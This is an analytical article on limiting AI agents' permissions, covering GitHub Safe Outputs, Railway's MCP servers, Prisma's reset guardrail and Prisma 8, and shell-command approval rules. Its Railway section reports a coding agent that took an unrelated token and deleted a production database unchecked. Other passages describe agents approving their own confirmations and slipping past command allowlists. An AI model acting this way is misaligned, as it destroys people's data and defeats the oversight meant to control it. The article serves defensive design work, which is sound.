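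Workflow authors can narrow a wildcard with conditions. An example in what appears to be an older edition of GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lets the agent close up to 20 issues, but only those with the label `automated` and a title beginning with `[bot]`. Other automated workflows probably created these issues. The conditions are much weaker if the agent may also add labels and edit titles on any issue, because it might then make any issue match before closing it.

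A limit of -1 removes the maximum, and the specification only recommends that the compiler warn about it. An author can also let whoever starts the workflow set the limit, so the person who reviewed the settings doesn't know how much the agent will be able to do.

Some settings change what an operation does. The job normally adds random characters to each new branch's name so that it can't match an existing one. One setting keeps the agent's chosen name unchanged, and another lets the job delete an existing branch with that name and recreate it from the agent's work. If both are on, `create_pull_request` can overwrite a colleague's branch, unless the workflow's author has restricted the branch names or GitHub's branch rules protect it.

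The current edition of GitHub's *Safe Outputs* also has operations for merging pull requests and for approving workflow runs that are waiting for permission, which the older edition lacks. GitHub places conditions on both. For example, the merging operation blocks merges into a repository's default branch or any protected branch. These conditions are more complicated than the fixed request behind `archive`, and a mistake in one could let unreviewed code through.

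An existing workflow can't use a new operation until its author lists it. By contrast, an agent that can use every tool on a server also gets any destructive tools the vendor adds later. However, if a workflow has no safe outputs section, the compiler gives the agent `create_issue` with a limit of one unless the author switches it off.

The broadest operations run other programs. An agent can start another workflow from a list the author approves, and that workflow can do anything its own credentials allow. Authors can also write their own jobs or turn any public GitHub Action, a packaged step for automated jobs, into a tool. The request may still have only a few typed fields, but exec(r) includes everything the other code does with them, so the author has to read that code to judge whether the contract is safe.

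### What the delay costs

The second job starts only after the agent exits, so the agent never sees the results of its requests. *Chain agentic workflows together*, a guide from the software consultancy SSW, warns against asking one agent to create issues and then link to them in pull requests, because the issues don't exist until the agent has finished. Its sample starts a second agent in another workflow to create the pull requests.

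GitHub offers partial remedies. The agent can give a new issue a temporary name and use it in later requests, and the job replaces the name with the real number once it has created the issue. A request can also depend on an earlier one, so that a comment announcing a change appears only if the change succeeded. However, the job doesn't reverse completed operations, so the earlier change remains even if the later request fails.

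Someone may also add code to a pull request while an agent is reviewing it, and the agent's approval might then appear to cover code it never read. The job therefore attaches the review to the version that the agent saw.

A request can still fail for a reason the first server didn't check, such as a label that doesn't exist in the repository. By then the agent can't correct it, so someone has to notice the error and run the workflow again.

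### Asking for a tool without receiving it

Suppose the agent in the sample finds that a new issue duplicates an older one. It should close the new one, but it has no tool for that.

The agent can report the gap with the `missing_tool` tool, which GitHub includes in every workflow with no limit on calls. Each call adds an entry to the workflow's log, and the workflow's author can also have it open an issue. The call doesn't add a tool or change a permission during the run. By contrast, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a scheme of permissions on loan in which an issuer can grant an agent's request while the agent is still working.

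The reports help authors decide which tools to add. For example, twenty requests for a way to close duplicates would be evidence for adding one. A companion tool, `missing_data`, lets the agent report information it couldn't find.

The author should still read the reports with suspicion, because the agent writes them and may be following an attacker's instructions. The agent could report that it needs to close issues anywhere in the repository when its task requires closing only the one that started the run. An author who agrees that the agent needs to close that one issue can add `close-issue` and leave the limit and the target at their defaults.

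## Railway: a tool server without delete commands and a deleted database

GitHub keeps its write token away from the agent, so the agent can't get around the list of permitted operations. Railway, which hosts web applications and databases, also started with a short list. Its first MCP server, published in August 2025, had no tool for deleting anything. But the server ran on the developer's computer, where a coding agent can usually read files and run commands. In April 2026 a coding agent found a Railway token in a file and used it to delete a customer's production database through Railway's general API.

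### Why the first server had no delete tools

On 1 August, Railway said in *Changelog #0249* (2025) that it was building the server, and asked users what it should do. In the discussion under Railway's *RFC*, one customer wrote that they would never trust an AI near production infrastructure. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who built the server, replied that this was exactly why the server wouldn't be able to delete services, functions or databases. People could still delete them through the dashboard, the API or Railway's command-line program (CLI). Another customer wanted agents to be able to run commands inside live containers. Abdelwahab thought this was far too risky, because a model might get stuck and decide to "delete the entire database and start over".

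The server came out on 15 August. Railway (2025) told users that the server left out destructive actions by design, so they needn't worry about their resources suddenly disappearing. In a more careful post on the design, Railway explained that an agent without delete tools is much less likely to do something destructive but can still run any CLI command. It added that none of the design decisions were "set in stone".

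The warning about the CLI mattered because developers had to install the CLI and log in before they could use the server, and each tool ran CLI commands. Railway presented this as an advantage because an agent could fall back on the CLI when a tool failed, as a person would, but this fallback also let the agent delete things.

Even without the CLI, the contract was not safe by construction against data loss. The agent could write code that connected to the project's database and erased it, then publish that code with the `deploy` tool. The `list-variables` tool returned the project's settings, which often include the database's address and password. One of the example prompts Railway now publishes is a request to save these settings in a file, where another agent might later find them.

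### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder describes the incident in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after 23 April 2026. Some reports give 25 April, which seems to be the day he wrote his account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane:

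1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which PocketOS uses for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage where a Railway service keeps its data.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token so that the CLI could add and remove custom domains.
4. It sent a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API using `curl`, a common program for making web requests. The API asked for no confirmation, and the volume held the production database.

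The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The command Crane prints went straight to the API, and neither he nor Railway says that the agent was using a Railway MCP server. Crane also criticises Railway for promoting a newer one, at mcp.railway.com, to people who use coding agents.

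Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The agent also quoted one of its standing instructions, which forbade destructive commands in the version-control program git unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory, and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that carries out deletions.

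### Where Railway's account differs

A few days later, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete` directly. The API treated the call like any other authenticated request, such as one from a deployment script.

The two accounts differ on what Railway's tokens could do. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root" and that none can be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access:

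- An account token covers everything in the user's account.
- A workspace token covers one workspace.
- A project token covers one project and can be limited to one environment.
- OAuth, a standard way to let an outside application act for a user, covers the permissions that the user grants to that application.

Crane's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. If his list is right, Crane was wrong to say that tokens couldn't be limited by environment. Crane's complaint about operations is better supported, because Railway's three kinds of token differ in which resources they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions none that can manage domains but not delete volumes.

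More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the old API call also deleted the records that depended on the volume, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Crane couldn't restore the data from that copy himself, so his customers went through Saturday without their recent bookings.

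### A safe contract beside an open API

Suppose an agent can reach several interfaces, numbered 1 to n, using any credential it has or can find. Let Rᵢ be the set of requests that interface i accepts. The agent cannot cause a dangerous effect through any single request only if

for every i from 1 to n, and every r in Rᵢ: exec(r) ∩ D = ∅

Railway's MCP server had no delete tool, but the company's general API still accepted `volumeDelete`. A restricted interface limits an agent only if the agent cannot reach the same service by another route.

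Abdelwahab overlooks this when he writes that the predefined tools of Railway's newer MCP server make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That could be true only if the agent has no other access to Railway. He explains in the same post that the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's protections by calling the API directly.

A filter on the MCP server would also have failed, because the request never passed through the server. Railway's tests of its own AI agent could not have helped either, because the agent that deleted the database came from another company and needed only a token and a web request. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't be possible and that the company had "evals for this".

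A token limited to managing domains would have stopped the deletion, because the API would have rejected the call no matter which program sent it. The agent could still have removed domains and cut customers off from their websites, but their data would have survived.

The narrower tokens that Railway offered might not have been enough. A token for the staging environment should have protected the production volume, assuming Railway enforces that boundary for volumes. But if the custom domains belonged to production, Crane would have needed a production token to manage them. That token might also have been able to delete a production volume, since Abdelwahab's description mentions no restriction that would prevent it.

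Without network access in the agent's shell, `curl` would have failed and the agent could not have used the token from there. The agent would also have lost the Railway CLI and the ability to download packages. An allowlist of websites could preserve some of these functions, but it would not protect against deletion if it included Railway's API. The API receives all requests at one address, and the request body specifies the operation, so a filter that checks only the address cannot distinguish a domain change from a deletion. A developer could cut off the shell's network access and still let the agent use Railway through an MCP server running outside the shell. The server's narrow set of operations would then limit what the agent could do to Railway, as long as the agent had no other way to reach it.

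Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He first suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent can look up the name and send it. He also suggests approval by text message or email, which would work if the agent had no access to the phone or mailbox.

With reversible deletion, the call would have succeeded, but Crane could have undone it. He contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay before permanent deletion would have been long enough.

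### A delay that covers every caller

Railway already had reversible deletion in its dashboard. According to its list of product updates, Railway added a grace period for deleted projects on 21 March 2025 and the ability to restore deleted volumes on 22 August 2025, a week after the first MCP server came out. For the next eight months, people could restore volumes they had deleted in the dashboard, but a program that called `volumeDelete` destroyed the volume immediately.

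On 1 May 2026, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that the API now worked the same way. A call to `volumeDelete` schedules the deletion, and the data can be recovered for 48 hours. Railway made the change because of the PocketOS incident, to stop a runaway script or an overeager agent from erasing data with one request. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

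Because the change is in the API, it protects every caller, including `curl`, the CLI, deployment scripts and MCP servers, and nobody has to recognise that a request came from an agent. Scripts that delete volumes can keep making the same call, but anyone who needs data such as leaked personal records deleted immediately now has to wait.

The API is still not safe by construction, because the data disappears after two days unless someone intervenes. If PocketOS had served offices that closed for the weekend, a volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday would have been gone by 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone noticed. The application may also stop working until someone restores the volume.

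The delay covers fewer kinds of loss than Railway's wording might suggest. Abdelwahab writes that "all deletes" are now reversible for 48 hours, but the announcement mentions only volumes. The delay also doesn't help if an agent connects to the database and deletes every row, because the volume itself has not been deleted. Recovering the rows requires a backup from before the deletion.

### How delete tools came back

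By the time of the incident, Railway had two newer MCP servers. One was part of the CLI, where it first appeared as an experiment in March 2026, in the release recorded in NewReleases' *github railwayapp/cli v4.32.0*. The code in Docs.rs' *railwayapp 4.46.0* shows that this server connects to Railway's general API with the user's own login. It therefore had a lot of excess authority, and Railway's developers could add a delete tool without asking users for new permission.

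The other was the hosted server at mcp.railway.com, which Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) announced on 17 April. De Arkland explains in *Better Rails for Agents* that every tool's definition takes up space in the model's context on every turn, and that models choose less well from long lists. The server had only seven tools for these reasons rather than safety concerns.

One of the seven tools, `railway-agent`, accepts a request in ordinary language and passes it to Railway's own AI agent, which has many more tools. Abdelwahab says that this agent stages all destructive operations so that the user can review them before they take effect. But another tool, `accept-deploy`, commits staged changes. A coding agent could apparently have used the first tool to stage the removal of a database and the second to carry it out. Railway labels `accept-deploy` as destructive so that the user's software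 will ask for approval, but the label is only a hint and does not enforce this.

A week after announcing the 48-hour delay, Railway made the CLI's server easier to install and gave it a tool for changing how many copies of a service run. Railway (2026) argued on 8 May that an agent that can deploy services, set variables and read logs should also be able to scale services. By this reasoning, the powers an agent already has are a reason to give it more.

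In June, De Arkland's *State of Railway* reported that Railway had deprecated its first MCP server, which had no delete tools. The CLI's server was now the default for coding agents, and Railway was adding tools to the hosted one according to what people used. Use of MCP had grown more than fivefold in a month. Under the heading "Rails, not handcuffs", De Arkland argues for making deployment safe enough for agents, since keeping them away from it forever would make them less useful. His example is a rule, enforced on Railway's servers, that lets a team deploy only from approved GitHub organisations. If Railway can't verify where the code came from, it refuses the deployment. Like the deletion delay, this rule applies whichever route the agent takes.

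On 4 September, Railway made the hosted server the default for agents that connect through the CLI, so that they would get the same tools and updates as Railway's plugins (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). The CLI's own server remained available as `railway mcp local`. Existing configurations kept working, so an agent set up to run `railway mcp` got a different list of tools once its owner updated the CLI.

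Railway's later documentation lists destructive tools on both servers. *Railway MCP*, a directory's copy of that documentation, shows 47 tools on the local server, including `remove_volume`, `remove_service`, `remove_bucket` and `delete_domain`. The announcements of 17 April, 8 May and 4 September don't mention these tools, so the evidence shows only that Railway added them after March 2026. De Arkland's argument for giving agents more freedom within enforced rules is the closest Railway comes to explaining why it added them.

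| Server | Period | Tools that remove things | Safeguards in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First local server | From 15 August 2025 | None | No delete tools |
| Hosted server at launch | From 17 April 2026 | `accept-deploy`, if someone has staged a removal | Label |
| CLI's local server | Documentation since September 2026 | `remove_volume`, `remove_service` and others | Label, preview and `confirm: true` |
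| Hosted server | Documentation since September 2026 | `delete-automation`, `delete-service-backup` and others | Labels, with approval for some tools |

Railway says that when an agent calls a destructive tool on the local server, the server first returns a preview. It carries out the operation only if the agent calls again with `confirm: true`. If the preview names the environment, the agent might notice that it has mistaken a production volume for a staging one. This step offers little protection against an agent following a planted instruction, because the agent supplies the confirmation. A person can approve or reject the operation only if the user's software asks for approval. Since this server calls Railway's general API, the 48-hour delay should still apply to a volume that it removes.

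The September change made the default safer for volumes, because the hosted server has no `remove_volume` tool. But the server's tool list has grown quickly, from 7 at launch to 11, 33 and then 61 in successive editions of the documentation. The last increase included most of the database tools, among them `delete-service-backup`, even though the loss of backups made the PocketOS deletion so damaging.

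The default connection also gives the server a broader credential than it needs. With OAuth, the user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access, but when the agent connects through the CLI, Railway attaches the user's ordinary login to every request. A developer can't substitute a project token, because the hosted server requires a user's identity for billing and audit records.

Railway recommends using its MCP server only in non-critical environments where possible. The example prompts on the same page include redeploying a service in production and turning on high availability for a production database.

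## Prisma: from blocking a reset command to removing it

Railway started without delete tools and added them later, while Prisma, which makes database tools, tightened its restrictions over time. In August 2025, Prisma began blocking AI agents from running a command that erases a whole database. A year later, it made a version without that command the default for everyone.

### Why the command existed

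Prisma ORM is a library that TypeScript applications use to read and write databases. Developers describe their tables in a schema file, and when they edit the file, the database has to change too. A migration is a file of commands that makes one of these changes, such as adding a column for phone numbers. Running all of a project's migrations in order on an empty database produces the current set of tables.

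On a developer's own machine, the database can easily stop matching this history, for example when someone adds a column by hand. The data there is usually disposable, so the quickest fix is to erase everything and start again. `prisma migrate reset` did this by dropping and recreating the database.

The reset command was dangerous because it acted on whichever database the project's settings pointed to. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) reports that older versions of Prisma also suggested the command whenever they found a database in a state they couldn't manage. A developer or an agent could erase all the data by answering "y" to one prompt. Prisma removed that prompt in version 6.5, released on 13 March 2025. According to the release notes, *npm prisma 6.5.0*, databases "can only be reset manually and explicitly".

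### Recognising an agent

Agents could still run the command themselves, so Prisma added a guardrail in version 6.15, on 27 August 2025. Burk (2025), in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, explains that the command-line program checks the environment it was started from, and names six agents it recognises: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit.

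Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, describes what happens when one of them runs the reset with `--force`, the flag that skips the usual confirmation:

1. The program refuses and prints an error naming the agent it has detected.
2. The error tells the agent to stop and explain to the user what it was about to do and why nobody could undo it.
3. If the user agrees, the agent reports this in an environment variable, `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION`, and the reset can go ahead.

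This filter depends on who sends the request, since a person and an agent type the same command. Its rule is

refuse the reset if recognised(caller) and consent is missing; otherwise run it

The rule protects the database only if the program recognises every agent and the variable always reflects a real decision by the user. The program can't verify either condition.

The list of agents is effectively a denylist. Prisma treats a new coding agent, or one that a company built for itself, as a person until it is added to the list, so its forced reset goes through. Burk doesn't say which signs the program checks for, but a known agent might also go undetected if it starts the reset through another program that hides those signs. Prisma could have refused every caller that hadn't proved it was human, but that would also block legitimate uses of `--force`, such as a script that resets a test database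 every night with no person present.

Consent is weak evidence that the user approved, because the agent supplies it, as it does the `confirm: true` argument on Railway's server. Sundarani recommends a standing instruction that the agent never approve its own actions, but concedes that a file of instructions is "prose, not enforcement".

Even a user who honestly consents can be mistaken, because they approve the reset as the agent describes it. If the agent mistakenly describes the database as a test database, the user may believe it. The guardrail doesn't help them notice the error, because it treats every database the same way. It even stops an agent from resetting a throwaway database that the agent created for the task, though this delays the user only briefly.

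The guardrail is most useful when a well-known agent makes an ordinary mistake, because the agent has no reason to hide its identity and may well follow the instructions in the error message.

### Removing the reset and the shadow database

Madden, the lead developer of Prisma 8, wants to make it impossible for anyone to start a catastrophic action, because he doesn't think better warnings are enough. He points out that database tools often print the name of the flag that overrides a warning, and an agent trying to complete the command adds the flag. In one case he cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 dropped tables, because the project's settings pointed at the production database and no tool checked for this.

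Prisma 8 therefore has no reset command for people or agents. The program no longer has to detect who is calling it to prevent a reset, and no flag or variable can restore the command.

Prisma 8 also removes a less obvious danger. To plan a migration, earlier versions replayed the project's whole migration history in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database, to work out what the real database should look like. They wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma usually created it automatically, but some hosting companies don't allow this, so their customers had to enter an address by hand. If someone entered the production database's address by mistake, planning a migration erased the production data.

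The guardrail's rule about resets wouldn't catch this mistake, because nobody has asked for a reset. Madden links the danger to a case from late July 2026, when a developer found every production table empty ten minutes into an agent session. His evidence is two social media posts, so the cause of that loss is less certain than the danger. Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the tables, without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database address to misconfigure.

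### Adding a phone number, before and after

Suppose a developer wants to add a `phone` column to the `user` table. In Prisma 7, she edits the schema and runs `prisma migrate dev`. The program replays the old migrations in the shadow database, then writes a new one containing a command like this:

`ALTER TABLE "user" ADD COLUMN "phone" text`

It runs the file on her development database, and later she applies the same file to production. The file contains only commands and doesn't check the state of the database.

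In Prisma 8, according to Prisma's upgrade guide, she edits the same schema and runs three commands:

1. `contract emit` turns the schema into what Prisma calls a contract, a record of the tables, fields and indexes that the application needs.
2. `migration plan` compares the old and new contracts and writes the migration. The `ALTER TABLE` command now comes with a check that the column is missing beforehand and another that it exists afterwards. The plan labels the change `additive`, whereas dropping a column would be `destructive`.
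3. `db migrate` reads the database's marker, a row that records which version of the contract the database matches. If the migration starts from a different version, the program refuses to run it. Otherwise it runs the checks and the command, then checks the whole schema.

The marker identifies a version of the contract, not a particular database. If production and the test database are at the same version, a migration meant for one will also run on the other. Madden's claim that a wrong connection string always leads to a refusal is therefore too strong.

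The sources also differ on what happens if a colleague has already added the column by hand. Madden says the program skips a step if its final check already passes. Prisma's documentation, *db migrate*, shows a similar case where a table already exists, so the first check fails and the migration stops. Neither outcome erases anything, though the second would once have prompted a suggestion to reset.

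Madden also says that if a migration's final check fails, the database is left unmodified. This is true for PostgreSQL and SQLite, which undo the whole attempt, but MongoDB can't do this for a migration, so any steps that ran before the failure remain in effect. Until a recent release candidate, the program wrongly reported to MongoDB users that nothing had changed.

These checks confirm that a migration did what its author planned, but the plan may have been to delete data. If an agent plans and applies a migration that removes the `phone` column, the checks can pass even though every phone number is deleted. A team can have its review process reject migrations labelled `destructive`, but the label doesn't stop an agent that runs `db migrate` itself.

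### Deletions that Prisma 8 still allows

For development databases, Prisma 8 has a quicker command, `db update`, which changes the tables to match the contract without writing a migration. In July it had a `-y` flag that, according to Madden, accepted every loss in the current plan. According to Prisma's *db update*, the user must now name each loss, for example with `--delete User.phone`, or keep the data by renaming the field. If the command runs without a terminal and a question is still unanswered, it fails before changing anything.

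The error then lists the open questions and the flags that would answer them, so an agent can copy the flags and run the command again. This is close to the habit Madden criticised in older tools. It is still an improvement, because each flag approves one named loss and the command rejects a flag that matches no question. An agent can't approve in advance whatever the command turns out to destroy, and anyone reading its commands afterwards can see which losses it approved.

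However, some names can cover many tables. If the contract no longer includes a group of tables called `billing`, `--delete billing` drops every table that the contract had declared in that group. Earlier release candidates left those tables in place.

An agent can therefore still empty a database by removing everything from the contract and approving each deletion. Madden argues that this would happen "in plain view of review". Review protects the data only if it happens before the agent applies the change, and an agent on a developer's computer can edit the file and run the command within a minute. The documentation says that production databases must not use `db update`, but gives the missing migration history as the reason and doesn't describe anything that enforces the rule.

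Prisma 8 has no ORM command that erases a whole database regardless of its contents, so it is safe by construction against that particular effect. The remaining commands can still cause some loss of stored data.

The same program also manages Prisma's hosting service. Madden's statement that it has no "delete the database" command is wrong there, at least for the current version. Prisma's *postgres* lists `postgres delete`, which permanently deletes a hosted database once the caller has confirmed its exact identifier. An agent could probably complete this confirmation by itself, just as it could type a volume's name, the confirmation Crane suggested for Railway.

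### Who loses the reset

Removing the command affects every developer who used it on a test database, while the guardrail affects only the agents it detects and the people who must answer their questions.

Prisma offers a new database in place of a reset. The command `npx create-db` creates a temporary one without an account, and `db migrate` can then build the tables. According to Prisma's documentation, the service deletes the database after 24 hours unless someone claims it, while Sundarani's article gives 72 hours. Creating a database is safer than resetting one, because doing it by mistake destroys nothing. But Prisma 8 has no command for filling the tables with sample data, so developers have to write their own script. To empty an existing database, they need another tool, such as a SQL client, which may have fewer safeguards than the old reset command.

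Many projects still have the reset command. Prisma 7, which includes it, remains supported, and Prisma directs users of MySQL, SQL Server and CockroachDB to that version for now. Prisma 8 was still in early access on 2 August 2026 (Prisma, 2026) and became the default download on 28 August as a release candidate (Prisma, 2026). It was still a release candidate on 6 November, when version 8.0.0-rc.23 introduced seven changes that could break existing applications (Releasebot, *Prisma Release Notes*, 2026). By default, new projects therefore get Prisma 8, which has no reset command, but its other commands may still change.

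### An agent with the database password

Neither design restrains an agent that has the production connection string, which contains the password. The agent can open its own connection and send SQL that drops a table, much as the agent at PocketOS called Railway's API directly. Madden and Sundarani both acknowledge this. A database role with fewer permissions would limit the damage under either design.

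Prisma 8 can at least detect some of this damage. If someone drops a table outside Prisma, the next `db verify` reports that the database no longer matches the contract. But the contract describes the structure of the tables, so `db verify` still passes if an agent deletes every row but keeps the tables.

Applications can also use optional checks that reject a `DELETE` command with no condition to select rows. These checks apply only to queries sent through Prisma's library, and a command whose condition matches every row would still pass.

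In the longer term, Madden wants to take the database password away from the agent. Prisma plans a service called the Migration Runner, which would hold the password and apply migrations on request, after making a backup. The agent would have only a token for Prisma's web API. Like GitHub's separate job for write requests, this design needs a credential with narrow permissions. Prisma's web API can also delete databases, and Burk's announcement links to a ready-made GitHub Action for doing so. Madden doesn't say whether a token could permit only migrations. If it couldn't, an agent that can no longer drop a table might still be able to delete the whole database.

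### Objections and evidence

Developers have criticized Prisma 8, but apparently not for lacking a reset command. In *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?* (September 2026), lead developer Madden answered a critical Reddit thread. By his account, its complaints were that Prisma had replaced its whole architecture, that the company now had an interest in selling its hosting, and that the new migrations made the underlying SQL feel more distant. The last complaint matters for safety because a reviewer who can't easily read the SQL may miss a harmful command. Madden replies that every PostgreSQL migration includes the literal SQL and that `migration show` displays it.

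There is little evidence of how well either design works. Burk and Madden don't report how many resets the guardrail stopped, how often agents approved their own requests, or whether fewer Prisma 8 users lose data. Madden says most data loss caused by agents comes from a handful of commands that change a database's structure, but he gives no count. Removing a command from Prisma would not have prevented one of his opening examples, in which an agent deleted a database server at Amazon together with its snapshots.

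## Coding agents that run shell commands

Prisma could remove its reset command because developers had another way to get an empty database. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, is much harder to take away from a coding agent. Agents use it to run tests, install packages and search through files, but they can also use it to erase those files.

Hadley Wickham makes the best argument against narrow contracts in his newsletter, *Tidy design principles*. *A coding agent is six functions in a trenchcoat* (2026) explains that a coding agent differs from other agents in its tools. A later post, *Help! My coding agent can run code*, argues that a set of small, safe tools can't do the whole job.

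### Safe file tools and the tasks they leave out

Wickham first shows that two rules can make file tools safe. The tools read and write only in the agent's working folder and its subfolders, and they never touch files whose names begin with a dot, which often contain passwords and keys. These rules are enough only if the user accepts that the agent can read everything else in the folder, including any passwords in ordinary files, and if git can undo a bad edit.

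Wickham gives two reasons why continuing to add small tools like these, and checking each one, doesn't work for coding agents. Agents handle large sets of tools poorly, presumably because their training data contains far more code than examples of choosing among special-purpose tools. Users also want help with tasks the designer never imagined. He accepts narrow contracts for customer support agents, where the company knows in advance what the agent is for.

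The second reason is stronger. Suppose a scientist asks why a script gives different results on two computers. The agent may need to compare package versions, check language settings and rerun half the script with extra output. Few designers would have written a tool for each step, and which steps the agent needs depends on the results of earlier ones.

### How much the number of tools matters

Measurements partly support the claim about large sets of tools. GitHub cut the list of built-in tools in its Copilot assistant for the VS Code editor from about 40 to 13 and put the others in groups that the model can open when needed. Success rates on programming benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

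Even a list of five tools can be too long. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed lists of five tools with lists that varied in length with the request and were shorter on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1 per cent of the time from the fixed lists and 93.1 per cent from the variable ones. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites losses of 7 to 85 per cent as tool catalogues grow, a range too wide to predict how any one agent will do.

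A developer can also shorten the list of tools by merging some of them, so these results don't show that an agent needs a shell. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* suggests replacing separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating events with one called `schedule_event`. The merged tool can still have a narrow contract.

Karthikeyan, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, compared code with narrow tools. Language models answered questions about data files either by writing Python or by calling tools from a set of 100, none of which could change the data. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 98.8 per cent of easy questions correctly with Python and 97.3 per cent with tools. On hard questions, which took about 16 tool calls on average, it scored 94.0 per cent with Python and 69.6 per cent with tools.

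The comparison is somewhat biased towards Python, because Karthikeyan and colleagues kept only questions on which several models' Python programs had agreed, and the models saw five sample rows of data when they wrote Python but not when they used tools. gpt-oss-120b's difficulty with tools seems to come from making many calls in the right order, whereas a program can combine the same operations in a single step. The length of the tool list doesn't explain the gap for this model. On the hard questions with a known tool-only solution, it scored 79.4 per cent with all 100 tools and 79.2 per cent with only the tools in that solution, though some small models did much better with the shorter list.

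Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* describes replacing most of an agent's 17 tools with a shell. The agent, which writes SQL to answer employees' questions, then succeeded on all five test questions instead of four, in less than a third of the time. Five questions are too few to show that it became more reliable. Vercel kept the tool that runs SQL, and the shell ran in an isolated environment containing files that describe the data.

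*Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) found that an agent using SQL correctly answered every question about a set of GitHub issues and pull requests, while one using a shell got 52.7 per cent right and cost over six times as much. SQL is also a general language, so the result supports choosing a language suited to the data over a shell, but it is little evidence about narrow tools.

### One tool that contains the others

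Wickham's example of a general tool is `run_r_code(code)`, which takes a string and runs it as a program in R, a language for statistics. The program can read a file, delete it, or send it to a website. Removing `delete_file` from the list of tools therefore doesn't stop the agent from deleting files if it also has `run_r_code`.

Replacing the shell with another language doesn't by itself limit what an agent can do. R has a function that runs shell commands, and a shell command can start R, so an agent with either tool can do everything it could do with the other. Most general-purpose languages can also start other programs. TACIT, a programming language for agent code, restricts what that code can express, but an agent with access to a shell can still start programs written in any language.

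The operating system still limits which files a shell's programs can change, services limit what a credential allows, and the network limits which computers the shell can reach. The designer therefore has to restrict the agent through these limits, or have each command judged before it runs.

Wickham calls an operation dangerous if undoing it would be expensive, slow or impossible. Deleting a file that git doesn't track is dangerous by this definition, as are spending money, sending an email and revealing a password. An operation counts as dangerous whichever program performs it, so a check has to work out a command's effect from its text.

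### Approving commands by their opening words

A coding agent can ask the user to approve each command. To reduce the number of questions, some agents let the user approve in advance every command that begins with certain words. This often misjudges commands, because the same program can do harmless and harmful things:

| Approved opening | A harmless command | Another command the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
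| `gh issue` | `gh issue list` lists issues on GitHub | `gh issue delete 42` deletes one |
| `git push` | `git push` sends new work to a shared repository | `git push --force` can overwrite a colleague's work |
| `find` | `find logs -name '*.log'` lists log files | `find logs -name '*.log' -delete` deletes them |

People who write command-line programs usually group operations by subject. They had no reason to make dangerous commands start differently from harmless ones. A rule that checks only how a command starts treats both commands in each row the same, so it must either allow the dangerous one or refuse the harmless one.

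Approving the longer prefix `gh issue list` solves the problem in the first row, but a longer prefix doesn't help with `find`, because the option that deletes files can come at the end of the command. One line can also contain several commands, which defeats this check as it did the first-word checks on SQL. A better check would have to account for every option of every program, and the programs change with each update.

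Rules that allow interpreters, programs that run code, are broader still. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows any Python program, including one that starts other commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed all commands, and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters, though Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules.

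Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study that tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub by running possible bypasses in an isolated environment. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

### Asking the user every time

Without such rules, the user has to read every command, and people soon stop reading carefully, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the company's figure in August 2026 was 97 per cent.

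Wickham estimates that 99.9 per cent of requests are safe. If he is right, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them, so these approval rates don't prove that users are careless.

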